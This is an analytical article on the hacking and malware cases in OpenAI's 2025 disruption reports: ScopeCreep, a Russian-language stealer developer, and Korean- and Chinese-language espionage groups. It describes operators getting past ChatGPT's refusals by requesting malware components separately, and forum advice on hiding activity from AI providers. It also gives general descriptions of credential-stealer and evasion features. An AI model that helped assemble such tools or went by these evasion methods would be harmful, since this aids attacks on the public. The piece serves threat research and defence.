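# Malware and cybercrime cases in OpenAI's 2025 disruption reports

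## How OpenAI's 2025 reports present a cyber case

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, bans people who use its models for hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. Since February 2024 it has published periodic disruption reports, which describe some of those bans in short case studies. Three came out in 2025. The February report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), has eight case studies. The June report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has ten. The October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has seven.

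Six of the 25 case studies in OpenAI's 2025 disruption reports concern hacking and malware. The February report has one, on accounts potentially linked to North Korea. The June report has two, one on a Russian-speaking developer whose malware OpenAI named ScopeCreep and one on accounts linked to the Chinese groups Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The October report has three, on Russian-speaking, Korean-language and Chinese-language operators. The other 19 case studies cover influence operations, scams, fake job applicants and surveillance.

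The count follows OpenAI's headings, which vary in scope. One October heading covers scam networks from three countries. A little hacking also appears outside the six cases. In a June case about a likely Chinese operation that posed as journalists and consultants, the users asked basic questions about network attack tools, and OpenAI judged their expertise low.

### The vocabulary of an intrusion

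Most of the technical terms in these cases describe parts of one common kind of break-in. The attacker often gets in by spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular target, such as a conference invitation addressed to one academic. If the target opens an attachment, the first thing to run may be a loader, a small program that fetches or starts the main malware. Using a separate loader lets the attacker keep it inconspicuous and change what it fetches.

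The main malware is often a remote-access trojan (RAT), which lets the attacker operate the victim's computer from afar. It may also be a credential stealer, which collects saved passwords, login cookies or similar data. A stolen login cookie can give an attacker access just as a password can, because a website may treat whoever holds it as already logged in. With either kind of malware, the attacker needs to send instructions to the infected machine and get data back, using servers and messages known as command and control (C2). A payload is the malicious program the attacker wants to run on the victim's machine. Obfuscation means disguising a program so that antivirus software and human analysts have trouble recognising it.

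A threat actor is the person or group behind malicious cyber activity, often known only by a label. Investigators usually begin with a cluster, a set of accounts or incidents they judge to be connected. Attribution is the further judgement of who is behind the cluster, and careful investigators state how confident they are in it.

Security companies make these judgements separately, so one group ends up with several names. CrowdStrike, an American security company, uses an animal for each country, with Panda for China and Chollima, a winged horse of Korean legend, for North Korea. Microsoft uses weather terms, with Typhoon for China and Sleet for North Korea. The names differ partly because of branding, but also because each vendor names what it has observed itself and vendors observe different things, as Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) explains. MITRE, the American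 non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, lists alternative names for each group but warns that they do not match exactly.

Sources differ, for example, on which names refer to the North Korean group Kimsuky. MITRE's *Kimsuky* (2019) lists six associated names, including Velvet Chollima and Emerald Sleet. CrowdStrike lists 17 for Velvet Chollima, including three of Microsoft's current names (Emerald, Ruby and Opal Sleet), so CrowdStrike apparently treats as one group what Microsoft tracks as several. In June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) announced a joint project with Microsoft to map their names onto each other. Until such maps are complete, a sentence like "these accounts match Velvet Chollima" leaves some uncertainty about which group is meant, in addition to any doubt about the match.

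### Four headings and a set of labels

OpenAI writes up each cyber case under four headings. "Actor" covers who the users seem to be, any ties to known groups and sometimes how OpenAI found them. "Behavior" covers how they used their accounts and what they seemed to be working towards. "Completions" means the text a model generates in reply to a prompt, though OpenAI mostly uses this section to describe what the users asked for. "Impact" covers the outcome, including the bans and any information shared with other companies.

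Under the Impact heading, OpenAI rates most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the content spread. It uses no scale for the six cyber cases. Instead, it usually judges whether the attacker gained a novel capability, meaning something they could not have got from public sources. This is narrower than uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker works with a model than without it. OpenAI also paraphrases the users' requests in all six cases and does not state in any of them how many accounts it banned.

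All the cases except the October one on Korean-language operators, five of the six, include a table that sorts sample activities into what OpenAI calls "LLM ATT&CK" categories (LLM stands for large language model). The categories date from February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI together described how five state-linked groups had been using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), was the first in its series of threat reports. Microsoft's report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), ended with nine categories that the company offered as a common taxonomy for tracking misuse. The table below lists the nine categories in plain words, with the number of 2025 cyber cases in which OpenAI used each label or a close variant.

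| Microsoft's category | What it covers | Cyber cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and their possible weaknesses | 2 |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts, including basic ones | 2 |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, malware among them | 2 |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and writing messages meant to win over or manipulate a target | 2 |
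| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software | 1 |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating or refining payloads | 4 |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in with normal activity | 4 |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around safeguards such as two-factor login | 0 |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing or modifying tools and planning operations | 0 |

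OpenAI also uses labels that are not among Microsoft's nine. One of them, "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity", covers what an attacker does once inside a system and appears in four of the five tables. Others cover infrastructure profiling and strategic planning. Microsoft had planned to work with MITRE on adding its categories to ATT&CK or to a sister catalogue for attacks involving AI, and in February 2025 OpenAI still called them "previously proposed" extensions. The table under that phrase nevertheless has a column headed "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which sounds more official than a list in a blog post's appendix. MITRE has since added its own technique to ATT&CK, *Query Public AI Services*, for attackers who use chatbots to research their targets, but it covers only part of Microsoft's list.

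The categories classify the kind of task a person brought to the model. They do not measure harm or show whether the model complied, whether the resulting code worked, or whether anyone ran it against a victim. The scripting category explicitly includes basic jobs that any system administrator might need done. In June OpenAI applied the same labels to fake job applicants, putting generated résumés in the social engineering category and a tool that moves the mouse automatically in the development category.

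The number of rows is also not a measure of volume. The ScopeCreep table appears to list the same request, about antivirus settings, twice. The categories are applied loosely too. In February, OpenAI put a request for code to get past security warnings under the development category, although Microsoft's list had a category for bypassing security features.

### The February case: accounts potentially linked to North Korea

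OpenAI's case "Cyber threat actors" began with a tip from an unnamed "trusted industry partner". OpenAI then found and banned accounts whose activity was "potentially associated" with North Korean groups.

OpenAI mentions two groups and gives different evidence for each. Some accounts behaved in ways consistent with Velvet Chollima, or Kimsuky, which MITRE says has spied on South Korean government bodies, think tanks and experts since at least 2012. Other accounts were potentially related to an actor that a "credible source" had linked to Stardust Chollima, also known as APT38. OpenAI names neither the actor nor the source, so outsiders cannot check either. Stardust Chollima specialises in stealing money, and MITRE credits it with attacks on banks, casinos and cryptocurrency exchanges in at least 38 countries, including the theft of $81 million from the Bank of Bangladesh in 2016.

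The users mostly wanted information on hacking tools and also showed an interest in cryptocurrency. OpenAI called this mixture typical of North Korean groups, which is fair, but it does little to distinguish Velvet Chollima (also known as Kimsuky) from Stardust Chollima. MITRE records that Kimsuky has stolen and laundered cryptocurrency to fund its own operations, and CrowdStrike lists both financial gain and intelligence gathering among the aims of each group.

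Much of the work was debugging. The users sought help with publicly available code for brute-force attacks on Remote Desktop Protocol, Microsoft's system for operating a Windows computer over a network. A brute-force attack tries large numbers of passwords until one works. The users also asked about vulnerabilities in various applications, discussed obfuscated payloads, and requested scripts to move files, run code in memory and obfuscate web content. They looked for ways to deceive cryptocurrency investors and traders, and worked on more generic phishing emails.

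They also researched open-source "Remote Administration Tools", also abbreviated RAT. The same program can serve a company's IT department or an intruder, depending on whether the computer's owner agreed to it. Much of the list is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for such dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or malicious work. These requests were suspicious largely because of the rest of the account's activity, and OpenAI wrote in October that it focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on single exchanges.

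After the Actor heading, OpenAI no longer separates the two sets of accounts. It refers to "the actor" in the singular and lists all the requests in one table, so a reader cannot tell which group made which request. OpenAI says the models either refused each request or gave an answer that offered no novel capability, but the table does not show which requests they refused.

If the Kimsuky link is right, the group had used OpenAI's models before. In 2024 Microsoft described Emerald Sleet using language models to find think tanks and experts on North Korea, draft text probably meant for spear phishing, understand publicly known vulnerabilities and get help with basic scripts. All of its accounts were shut down at the time. The February 2025 list contains much more about attack tools, but the two write-ups are samples chosen by different companies, and the 2025 one mixes in a second group's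 activity, so the difference is weak evidence of a change in how Kimsuky works.

In one episode, the users revealed several "staging URLs" while debugging code related to the places where macOS starts programs automatically, which malware uses to survive a restart. Staging URLs are web addresses where an attacker keeps files ready for download, in this case compiled programs. Security vendors did not appear to know these programs. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service that shares its findings with the security community, and reported that a number of vendors now reliably detect the programs.

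The most useful result of the case is probably that potential victims gained some protection because a user who wanted a bug fixed had shown an investigator where the malware was. OpenAI did not publish the addresses or name the files, the scanning service or the vendors, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of this result. It also gave no indication of whether the programs had ever infected anyone.

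### What OpenAI can and cannot see

The episode shows why OpenAI claims a "unique vantage point" for AI companies. An email provider may see a phishing message go out and a hosting company may see the server, but an AI company can see work that users haven't finished. OpenAI can read users' prompts, including any code or error messages they paste in, and the model's replies. It also has account data, such as the registration email address, the hours of activity and the network the user connects from. In the ScopeCreep case, crash reports the developer pasted in revealed live C2 infrastructure to OpenAI.

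OpenAI can mostly see only what happens on its own service. Someone who gets code from ChatGPT does the rest of the work elsewhere. OpenAI wrote of the Russian-speaking developer in its October report that its models had not run any of the actor's tools and that it could not independently verify activity off the platform. OpenAI has to learn from others, if at all, whether a program was finished, whom it infected and what it stole.

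Outside sources fill some of the gaps. The February case started from a tip. In June, OpenAI found ScopeCreep samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and in October it tied accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups through posts in a Telegram channel. But the gap is wider for malware than for propaganda, which has to appear in public to have any effect. In one June influence case, OpenAI could compare 220 comments that a network had generated with the 199 displayed under a TikTok video. It can't make the same comparison for a snippet of code once someone has rewritten it, compiled it and combined it with other code.

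OpenAI also cannot see what people do with other companies' models. Users of the Vixen and Keyhole Panda accounts asked for help setting up models such as DeepSeek, a Chinese system, on their own machines. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded talk from October, principal investigator Ben Nimmo said that because users hop between models, an investigator may only get a moment when somebody "shines a flashlight" on what they are doing. He described an influence operation that OpenAI had banned in 2024. Its social media accounts went quiet for about ten weeks, then started posting again with text that no longer came from OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where the operators went after that.

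## Two Russian-speaking malware developers

The Russian-speaking developers in OpenAI's June and October reports both used ChatGPT to work on Windows malware for stealing passwords. The June developer's malware is called ScopeCreep, but the October developer's tools have no name.

### ScopeCreep

The developer of ScopeCreep tried to avoid detection. According to OpenAI, they signed up for ChatGPT with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to their code, then abandoned the account and opened another. Someone reviewing a single account would probably have seen little more than ordinary debugging. OpenAI still detected the activity through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but it does not explain how that process works or how it connected the accounts.

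The developer lured victims with a fake copy of Crosshair X, a popular program that draws an aiming mark on the screen for video game players. The fake was offered in a public code repository that impersonated the real tool. Trend Micro's *BoryptGrab Stealer Targets Users via Deceptive GitHub Pages* describes a similar campaign that spread a credential stealer through downloads posing as game cheats and other free tools. That campaign has no known link to ScopeCreep.

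A player who ran the fake crosshair tool started a loader, which fetched more malicious files from the developer's server and ran them. The later stages were meant to gain higher privileges on the computer, survive a restart, and send the developer any passwords, login cookies and access tokens saved in the browser. The malware would also post an alert about each new victim to the developer's Telegram channel. OpenAI also lists remote access among the malware's capabilities.

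Most of the malware's other features were meant to hide it. The downloaded files were disguised to evade scanners that look for known patterns. Part of the malware ran inside a legitimate program, and a packer, which wraps a program in a protective layer, made the files harder to analyse. The malware also tried to add itself to the list of items that Windows' built-in antivirus skips. It sent traffic through proxies, or relay servers, to conceal where connections came from and to imitate the victim's location. Imitating the location may also have helped with the theft, since some websites block a login cookie that suddenly appears in another country.

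The developer asked ChatGPT for help with networking code that kept failing to complete a web request, and with errors involving certificates, the files that let two computers set up an encrypted connection. The developer also wanted to move the C2 server from basic software to something fit for steady use, which suggests they expected real traffic. Other requests concerned the Telegram alerts, the antivirus exclusions and a file that would run the developer's code whenever a particular legitimate program started.

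These requests match four of the eight features that OpenAI highlights in the malware: hiding inside a legitimate program, antivirus exclusions, Telegram alerts and an unusual encrypted channel to the server. None of the listed requests concerns stealing passwords and cookies, the malware's main purpose. The developer may have written that part alone, copied it from somewhere, or got it from ChatGPT in a conversation that OpenAI left out, since OpenAI lists only a sample of the requests. OpenAI says that the developer kept asking for new features and that the malware's range of techniques resulted from this. It is unclear how much of the code came from ChatGPT.

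When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the code and stack trace into ChatGPT. A stack trace records the steps a program was carrying out when it failed, and it often includes file names and other details of how the program works. This material showed OpenAI the developer's tools and the C2 servers then in use. Limiting each account to one conversation gave little protection, because a live server's address is useful to an investigator even if the conversation is short. The same address in two accounts could also have linked them, though OpenAI does not say whether that happened.

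OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the repository's host, which it does not name, to take the repository down. This closed the only distribution route that OpenAI describes. OpenAI does not say whether anyone shut down the C2 servers, which the malware could have kept contacting from the computers of people who had already run the fake tool.

OpenAI believes it caught ScopeCreep early. It says the malware was "likely active in the wild", noting that some samples had appeared on VirusTotal, but it saw no sign of widespread interest or distribution and reports no confirmed victims. A sample on VirusTotal is weak evidence of an infection, because cautious people also upload files they never ran, and malware authors upload their own work to see whether antivirus programs detect it.

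### The October developer

In the October case, OpenAI describes a set of ChatGPT accounts that it connects to one Russian-language operator, who used proxies and short-lived hosting. It says the accounts appear to be affiliated with Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel dedicated to those groups. The case includes no bait or malware samples.

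OpenAI does not name the channel or the groups, or describe the posts. Posting in such a channel is good evidence that someone associates with criminals, but it does not show which gang they belong to, if any, or whether they planned to use the tools themselves or sell them.

ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, according to OpenAI, so the operator mostly asked for separate components and probably assembled them elsewhere. The table below lists the main components and their purposes.

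| Component | What it is for |
|---|---|
| In-memory loaders | Running malware without leaving an ordinary program file on the disk for antivirus software to find |
| Crypters and other obfuscation | Changing how a program looks so that scanners do not recognise it |
| Ways around Windows warnings | Avoiding the prompts that appear before an untrusted program runs or gains extra rights |
| Browser data extraction | Collecting saved passwords and login cookies, which browsers store in encrypted form |
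| Wallet file reading | Finding cryptocurrency wallet data on a victim's computer |
| Clipboard monitoring and replacement | Reading what a victim copies, or swapping a copied payment address for the thief's own |
| Upload scripts and a Telegram bot | Sending stolen files to the operator |
| RAT components | Watching a victim's screen and imitating their mouse and keyboard |
| Proxies and tunnels | Hiding the operator's location and carrying traffic to and from other machines |

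In its subtitle for the case, OpenAI says the developer was "vibe-coding" these tools. Vibe coding informally means describing a program to a model and accepting the code it writes without much checking. The term suggests an amateur, which fits poorly with the rest of OpenAI's account, in which many prompts required deep knowledge of Windows and the operator debugged the code over several rounds.

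Other requests were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk and automating job applications. OpenAI does not explain what the job applications were for. The routine requests are weak evidence that the operator lacked skill, since an expert may well use a chatbot for dull work.

The operator used a small number of accounts and repeatedly returned to the same code across conversations. OpenAI took this as a sign of ongoing development rather than occasional testing. It disabled the accounts and shared technical indicators with industry partners, but did not report what the partners did with them.

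### How the two cases compare

The ScopeCreep developer spread the work across throwaway accounts, while the October operator kept it in a few accounts. OpenAI caught both, despite the ScopeCreep developer's extra precautions. Its reports can cover only people it caught, so others may have used throwaway accounts without being detected, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many.

Neither developer was a beginner, as OpenAI says both knew how Windows works internally. The October operator made a wider range of requests, including some about cryptocurrency theft. Their skills are hard to compare further because OpenAI paraphrases the requests and publishes none of the code. The ScopeCreep developer took care to discard an email address after one conversation, but carelessly pasted in details of a working server.

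The evidence of real attacks is stronger for ScopeCreep, which had a public download page and samples on VirusTotal. For the October tools, OpenAI describes only what the operator was trying to build and does not report that anyone finished or used the malware.

Attribution is somewhat stronger in the October case, where Telegram posts point to criminal circles. OpenAI describes the ScopeCreep developer only as Russian-speaking. It does not name a person or a known group in either case.

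OpenAI does not link the two developers. Both of their tools targeted browser passwords and cookies, used Telegram to report back, and relied on proxies. These features are common in credential stealers, so the overlap is weak evidence that the same people were involved. The different account habits are also only weak evidence that different people were involved, because a person can change habits between spring and autumn.

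Speaking Russian also does not show that a developer works for the Russian state, or even lives in Russia. Millions of people in other countries speak the language, and it is common on criminal forums. OpenAI's wording in June reflects this, since OpenAI wrote that the accounts behind a German-language influence operation "appeared to originate from Russia" but did not say where ScopeCreep came from.

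A claim of state backing needs more evidence than the language a developer speaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the hacking group APT28 "Russian government-backed" and describes its use of new malware against Ukraine. OpenAI does not claim that either developer had state backing. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* nonetheless described the June bans as a crackdown on accounts allegedly linked to "nation-state actors" and gave the ScopeCreep developer as an example.

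### No outside analysis

No security company appears to have published its own analysis of either developer's malware, so both accounts depend on OpenAI alone. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) retells OpenAI's account of ScopeCreep. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* and a summary by the security company Anvilogic (2025) do the same for the October case.

Someone, such as a security company, may have studied the same malware under another name. Readers would have no way to match the two, because OpenAI invented the name ScopeCreep and published no file fingerprints or server addresses in either case.

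Even a good outside analysis might not confirm ChatGPT's part in the work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, malware that analysts first took for the work of a coordinated team. They learned that AI had helped build it only because of a security lapse, not by studying the malware. An outside analyst could test OpenAI's claims about what ScopeCreep did and how far it spread, but would need the conversations to check what the developer asked ChatGPT.

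### How a hosted model exposes an attacker

ChatGPT is a hosted model, so it runs on its provider's computers and not on the user's. This is a problem for malware developers because the real code and error messages that let a model give better help with a bug are also what an investigator would most like to see. OpenAI noted the irony that the ScopeCreep developer had used ChatGPT to speed up the work and had thereby given OpenAI the chance to stop it.

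Google has reported a similar case. An Iranian state-sponsored group, which Google Threat Intelligence Group calls TEMP.Zagros and others call MuddyWater, asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script that received encrypted commands and carried them out. The script contained the group's C2 server address and encryption key. Google says this information helped it disrupt the wider campaign. Both companies have an interest in showing that misuse of their products leads to detection, but the mechanism is simple and their accounts are plausible.

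For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums in the first seven months of 2025. Experienced users knew that AI companies monitor their services, and they generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. In April 2025, one user told others to remove all confidential details from their questions, even folder names, and to treat each new chat as if the police had called them in for questioning. Another pointed out that Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, gives less protection to someone who keeps logging in to the same OpenAI account.

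The ScopeCreep developer followed the advice about accounts but not the advice to remove details. That advice is hard to follow when debugging, because the detail a user removes may be the one that explains the crash. Dupont and colleagues found fears about operational security in only 3.2% of the conversations, or about five of them.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that many criminal AI services advertised privacy or reduced logging by early 2026. Some were wrappers, which pass a customer's requests to a commercial model. A wrapper may hide the customer's identity from the model's provider, but the provider can still receive the customer's code, and the wrapper's seller may have it too. Forum users in the study by Dupont and colleagues worried that criminal AI services could be traps or contain backdoors for stealing their data.

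Exposure is also a limited defence because the provider has to notice the activity, and attackers who switch between models, as Nimmo described, show each provider only part of their work.

An attacker can avoid the provider by running an open model on their own machine. Security companies disagree about how common this is. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, describes criminals shifting to private models without safeguards. Check Point Research found in early 2026 that interest was growing but use was still limited, partly because local models performed worse.

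More recent evidence suggests that many hackers still accept the risk of a hosted model. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August on a study by Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. Talos examined AI chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, some from machines running Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The hackers mostly used closed models, which a company controls and usually hosts. But hackers who expose their logs by accident are probably not the most careful ones, and careful hackers may be more likely to run their own models.

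## Chinese- and Korean-language groups, and what security vendors found

Outside researchers know much more about the groups in the other three cases from June and October than about the two Russian-speaking developers. Researchers have tracked Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, the groups in the June case, for years. For the two October cases, security companies had already examined phishing emails and malware that may come from the same operations.

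### Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda

Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda are CrowdStrike's names for two Chinese espionage groups, also called APT5 and APT15. In June OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that "used infrastructure related to" both groups. The users wrote in Chinese and English, and OpenAI sorted them by the kind of work they did.

Some did research and reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies a target before trying to break in. They wanted better scripts for checking which services a server offers to the network, and a script for brute-force attacks on file servers. They also used browser automation meant to get past login pages and capture login tokens. OpenAI's table of sample activities also lists more openly hostile work, such as suggesting ways to exploit known software flaws and making malware harder to analyse.

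Other users did ordinary IT work. They configured firewalls, name servers and VPNs, prepared software for computers without an internet connection, and wrote web and Android apps. Both hacking groups and legitimate organisations need this kind of work, so OpenAI presumably found these dual-use requests suspicious because of the network they came from.

Several users looked for public information on the US military and its technology. They asked about Special Operations Command, satellite communications, the locations of particular ground station terminals, government identity cards, and the equipment used in two networks that carry classified information. They also asked which companies support these systems. Knowing the companies could help a spy, since a supplier may be easier to break into than a military network. But a journalist or a competing supplier might ask many of the same questions,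 and OpenAI does not report an attack on any of the companies.

One user researched how to automate penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. A language model would read the results of a network scan, write the next commands, and repeat the process with their output. The user considered both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's table mentions scripts designed to work with OpenAI models. A tool built on OpenAI's models would have sent the company the results of each scan. OpenAI does not say that the user finished such a tool or attacked anyone with it.

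Another user wrote code to make a fleet of Android phones post and like content on several social networks by imitating swipes and taps. This looks more like an influence operation than espionage. Some of the users may have worked for a contractor with several clients, though OpenAI does not raise this possibility and the mixture of tasks is only weak evidence for it. *Tall Tales*, a 2026 report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a market in which private Chinese companies sell state agencies services ranging from reconnaissance to social media monitoring.

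OpenAI does not explain which infrastructure connected the accounts to the two groups, or which users belonged to which group. This omission matters because Chinese groups often share infrastructure. MITRE's *SPACEHOP Activity* (2025) describes one example, a network that relays traffic through a chain of machines to hide its origin. Both APT5 and APT15 used it to scan for targets and exploit software flaws, and researchers saw it operating from January 2019 to May 2024.

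Such relay networks are common. According to Computer Weekly, the security company Mandiant found in 2024 that no single espionage group controls them and that an internet address may stay in one for as little as 31 days. BushidoToken's *Project ORBITAL* (2026), from a threat intelligence blog, lists seven Chinese groups that use them, including both Pandas.

If OpenAI matched the accounts to addresses in a network like this, the match would be fair evidence that a China-linked group was involved but poor evidence of which one. It would also explain why OpenAI named two groups while saying that the activity came from "the same networks". OpenAI may have had better evidence, such as a server that only one group controlled, but it published none. It links to MITRE's pages on the two groups' history but cites no outside report on the activity it saw, so readers can't compare its account with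 an independent one.

### The Korean-language accounts and the embassy campaign

In October OpenAI described a cluster of accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean and wanted help with malware and command and control (C2). Many of the accounts were active only for narrow periods, and each focused on one kind of task, such as converting Chrome extensions to Safari or setting up a VPN on a Windows server. This looks like a team dividing its work, although one careful person could also have kept the tasks separate.

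The users explored ways to run malware in memory and worked on scripts to extract passwords and cookies from browsers. They imitated the checks that websites use to tell people from bots, which would make a fake login page more convincing. They drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, that appeared to come from government bodies or financial companies. They also asked about cloud storage and GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

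OpenAI saw an overlap with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described in August. According to Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt*, the attackers sent at least 19 spear phishing emails between March and July 2025, mostly to European embassies in Seoul. They posed as diplomats, military protocol officers and the editor of a diplomatic magazine. In May they invited staff at several embassies to a US Independence Day celebration.

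Trellix also collected 54 decoy documents, harmless PDFs meant to make the emails look genuine. They covered more than a dozen themes in languages including Korean, English, Persian, Arabic, French and Russian. Many coincided with real events, such as a recurring investment exhibition in Iran.

Opening the disguised attachment started a loader. The loader uploaded a description of the victim's computer to a private GitHub repository and looked there for the location of the main malware, a variant of an existing RAT called XenoRAT. The RAT could record keystrokes, take screenshots and use the webcam and microphone. Using GitHub for C2 helped the attackers because a company's security software detects only a connection to a website that many of the company's programmers visit anyway.

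Trellix attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, one of the North Korean groups OpenAI had mentioned in February. The targets matched Kimsuky's interest in foreign policy, and the attackers used servers that researchers had already tied to the group. One was a rented server in Seoul whose address appeared in the emails and in the attackers' logs.

The attackers' working hours, however, pointed to China. Trellix placed 62% of their activity in UTC+8, the time zone used in China, and 35.5% in UTC+9, used in both Koreas. They kept office hours from Monday to Friday and stopped for three days over the Qingming festival in April and for several days around China's Labour Day holiday in May. Their breaks matched Korean holidays poorly.

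The lack of phishing on the two Chinese holidays is weak evidence, because both fall within gaps of 19 days or more in Trellix's list of emails. The argument depends mainly on the pauses in the attackers' GitHub activity.

Trellix considered three explanations: North Koreans working from China, a Chinese group imitating Kimsuky, or Chinese resources supporting a North Korean operation. It still named North Korea as the sponsor, and had medium confidence that the operators worked from China or were culturally Chinese. The first explanation seems the simplest. Trellix cites US indictments that place North Korean hackers in China and Russia, and people living in China might well take Chinese holidays off.

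The accounts OpenAI described showed the same two time zones, the same language as some of Trellix's lures, and similar themes. OpenAI considered this consistent with what researchers know of North Korean groups, but said it could not independently attribute the activity. It added that it blocks access from North Korea, but did not explain how this affects attribution. A North Korean user would presumably have to connect through another country, so the connection's location would not establish who they were.

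This caution seems right, because South Koreans also write in Korean and live in UTC+9, and several other countries share UTC+8 with China. Even a firm match to the embassy campaign would not have shown whether the operators were North Korean or Chinese.

The ChatGPT users' requests only partly match Trellix's findings. The closest similarity is that the users asked about retrieving files from GitHub and handling access tokens. The embassy malware did both, but so do many ordinary programs. The users' phishing drafts were often about cryptocurrency, whereas the lures Trellix found were mostly about diplomacy. Some accounts were used to work on Mac software, while the embassy malware ran on Windows. These differences do not disprove the link, because one group could easily run several operations, but the similarities that support it are fairly general.

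OpenAI thought the operators behind the malicious programs Trellix described might have been using ChatGPT while preparing to deliver malware through GitHub and cloud storage, but it found no evidence that its models had produced those programs. The lack of evidence is unsurprising, since the main malware was a variant of an existing remote access trojan (RAT). The models could still have helped in smaller ways, such as with a script.

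Trellix does not mention AI use. A language model would make it easier to produce dozens of decoys in several languages, but the attackers also took material from published sources and reused their own documents, and Trellix found at least eight sets of duplicates or near-duplicates. The omission is weak evidence either way, because Trellix was investigating how the attack worked and who was behind it, and a decoy written with ChatGPT may look no different from one written without it.

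### "Phish and Scripts" and the groups it matched

The users in OpenAI's "Phish and Scripts" case wrote in Chinese and used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware development. They usually asked for a short, polite email from an invented academic, industry contact or conference organiser, then had the model adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a particular institution. The emails were in English, Japanese, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). The signatures still contained implausible contact details.

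They asked for help with malware code in the programming language Go. They wanted a program that would contact a server over an encrypted connection, collect commands, run them on the victim's computer and return the results. They also asked how to install common scanning tools and how to find out which antivirus software a computer has. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed details of encryption with ChatGPT but still used a single fixed key, so anyone who extracted it from the malware might be able to read the traffic.

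OpenAI connected the accounts to a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch and Volexity, another security company, calls UTA0388. The most specific evidence is that someone registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that the attackers had reportedly also used to send phishing messages. Proofpoint says the group sent its emails from addresses it owned, which makes it less likely that a forged sender address produced a false match. OpenAI also found that details of the users' Go code overlapped with published descriptions of the group's malware. Together these are much stronger evidence than a shared language or time zone, though as far as OpenAI says, the address directly ties only one account to the group.

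Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, published in July 2025, describes how UNK_DropPitch targeted analysts at large investment banks in April and May. The analysts specialised in Taiwanese semiconductors and technology. The attackers posed as a fictitious investment firm that wanted to collaborate. In June they targeted American universities and think tanks. Both sets of targets fit the interests OpenAI saw in the ChatGPT accounts.

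The emails delivered HealthKick, a crude program that let the attackers run commands on a victim's computer. It expected the same piece of data twice at the start of each message from its server, and Proofpoint could not tell whether this was deliberate. A later tool handled errors so badly that its routine check-in messages became mixed up with the operators' commands. The commands also contained typing mistakes, so Proofpoint concluded that a person was probably entering them by hand, but it did not mention AI.

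Volexity does discuss AI in its report *APT Meets GPT*. Callum Roxan, Killian Raimbaud and Steven Adair published it on October 8, 2025, according to Malpedia, an online malware catalogue. Volexity calls the malware GOVERSHELL and treats HealthKick as its earliest version. The table below lists the five variants that The Hacker News (2025) reported from Volexity's findings.

| Variant | First seen in 2025 | What it could do |
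|---|---|---|
| HealthKick | April | Run commands on the victim's computer |
| TE32 | June | Run commands through PowerShell, a Windows tool for administrators |
| TE64 | Early July | Also collect system information and check a server for new instructions |
| WebSocket | Mid-July | Run PowerShell commands, with an update feature that the developers had not finished |
| Beacon | September | Run PowerShell commands and vary how often the malware contacts its server |

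Several of these features resemble what the users asked ChatGPT for, including PowerShell commands, system information and regular contact with a server. The users also wanted a channel using WebSocket, which keeps a connection open so that both sides can send messages at any time. OpenAI does not date the requests, so they may have come before or after the matching variant appeared. The overlap is also more likely to be with the later variants than with HealthKick, which its developers wrote in a different language, C++.

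*Attacking Asia with AI*, by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, treats the malware's move from C++ to Go and its repeated rewriting as signs of AI-written code. This is weak evidence on its own, because human programmers also change languages and start again. OpenAI's account of the Go requests is far better evidence that the developers used a model, though it does not show how much of the finished malware the model wrote.

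Citizen Lab later found more targets. In July 2025 the World Uyghur Congress, a Uyghur rights group, received an email from a supposed researcher at a human rights institute that does not appear to exist. A link in the email led to HealthKick. A Tibetan activist received a nearly identical message from the same address. Volexity had also seen that address in its investigation. These emails support OpenAI's statement that the users targeted ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

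The boundaries of the group remain unclear. Citizen Lab found that some of the same people and organisations also received fake login pages from what it considers a separate group, Glitter Carp. It suspects the two coordinate but does not know whether they work together directly or only receive tasks from the same client. Elsewhere in its report, Citizen Lab says Volexity observed Glitter Carp itself, which is hard to reconcile with treating the two groups as separate.

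### Signs of automation in the emails

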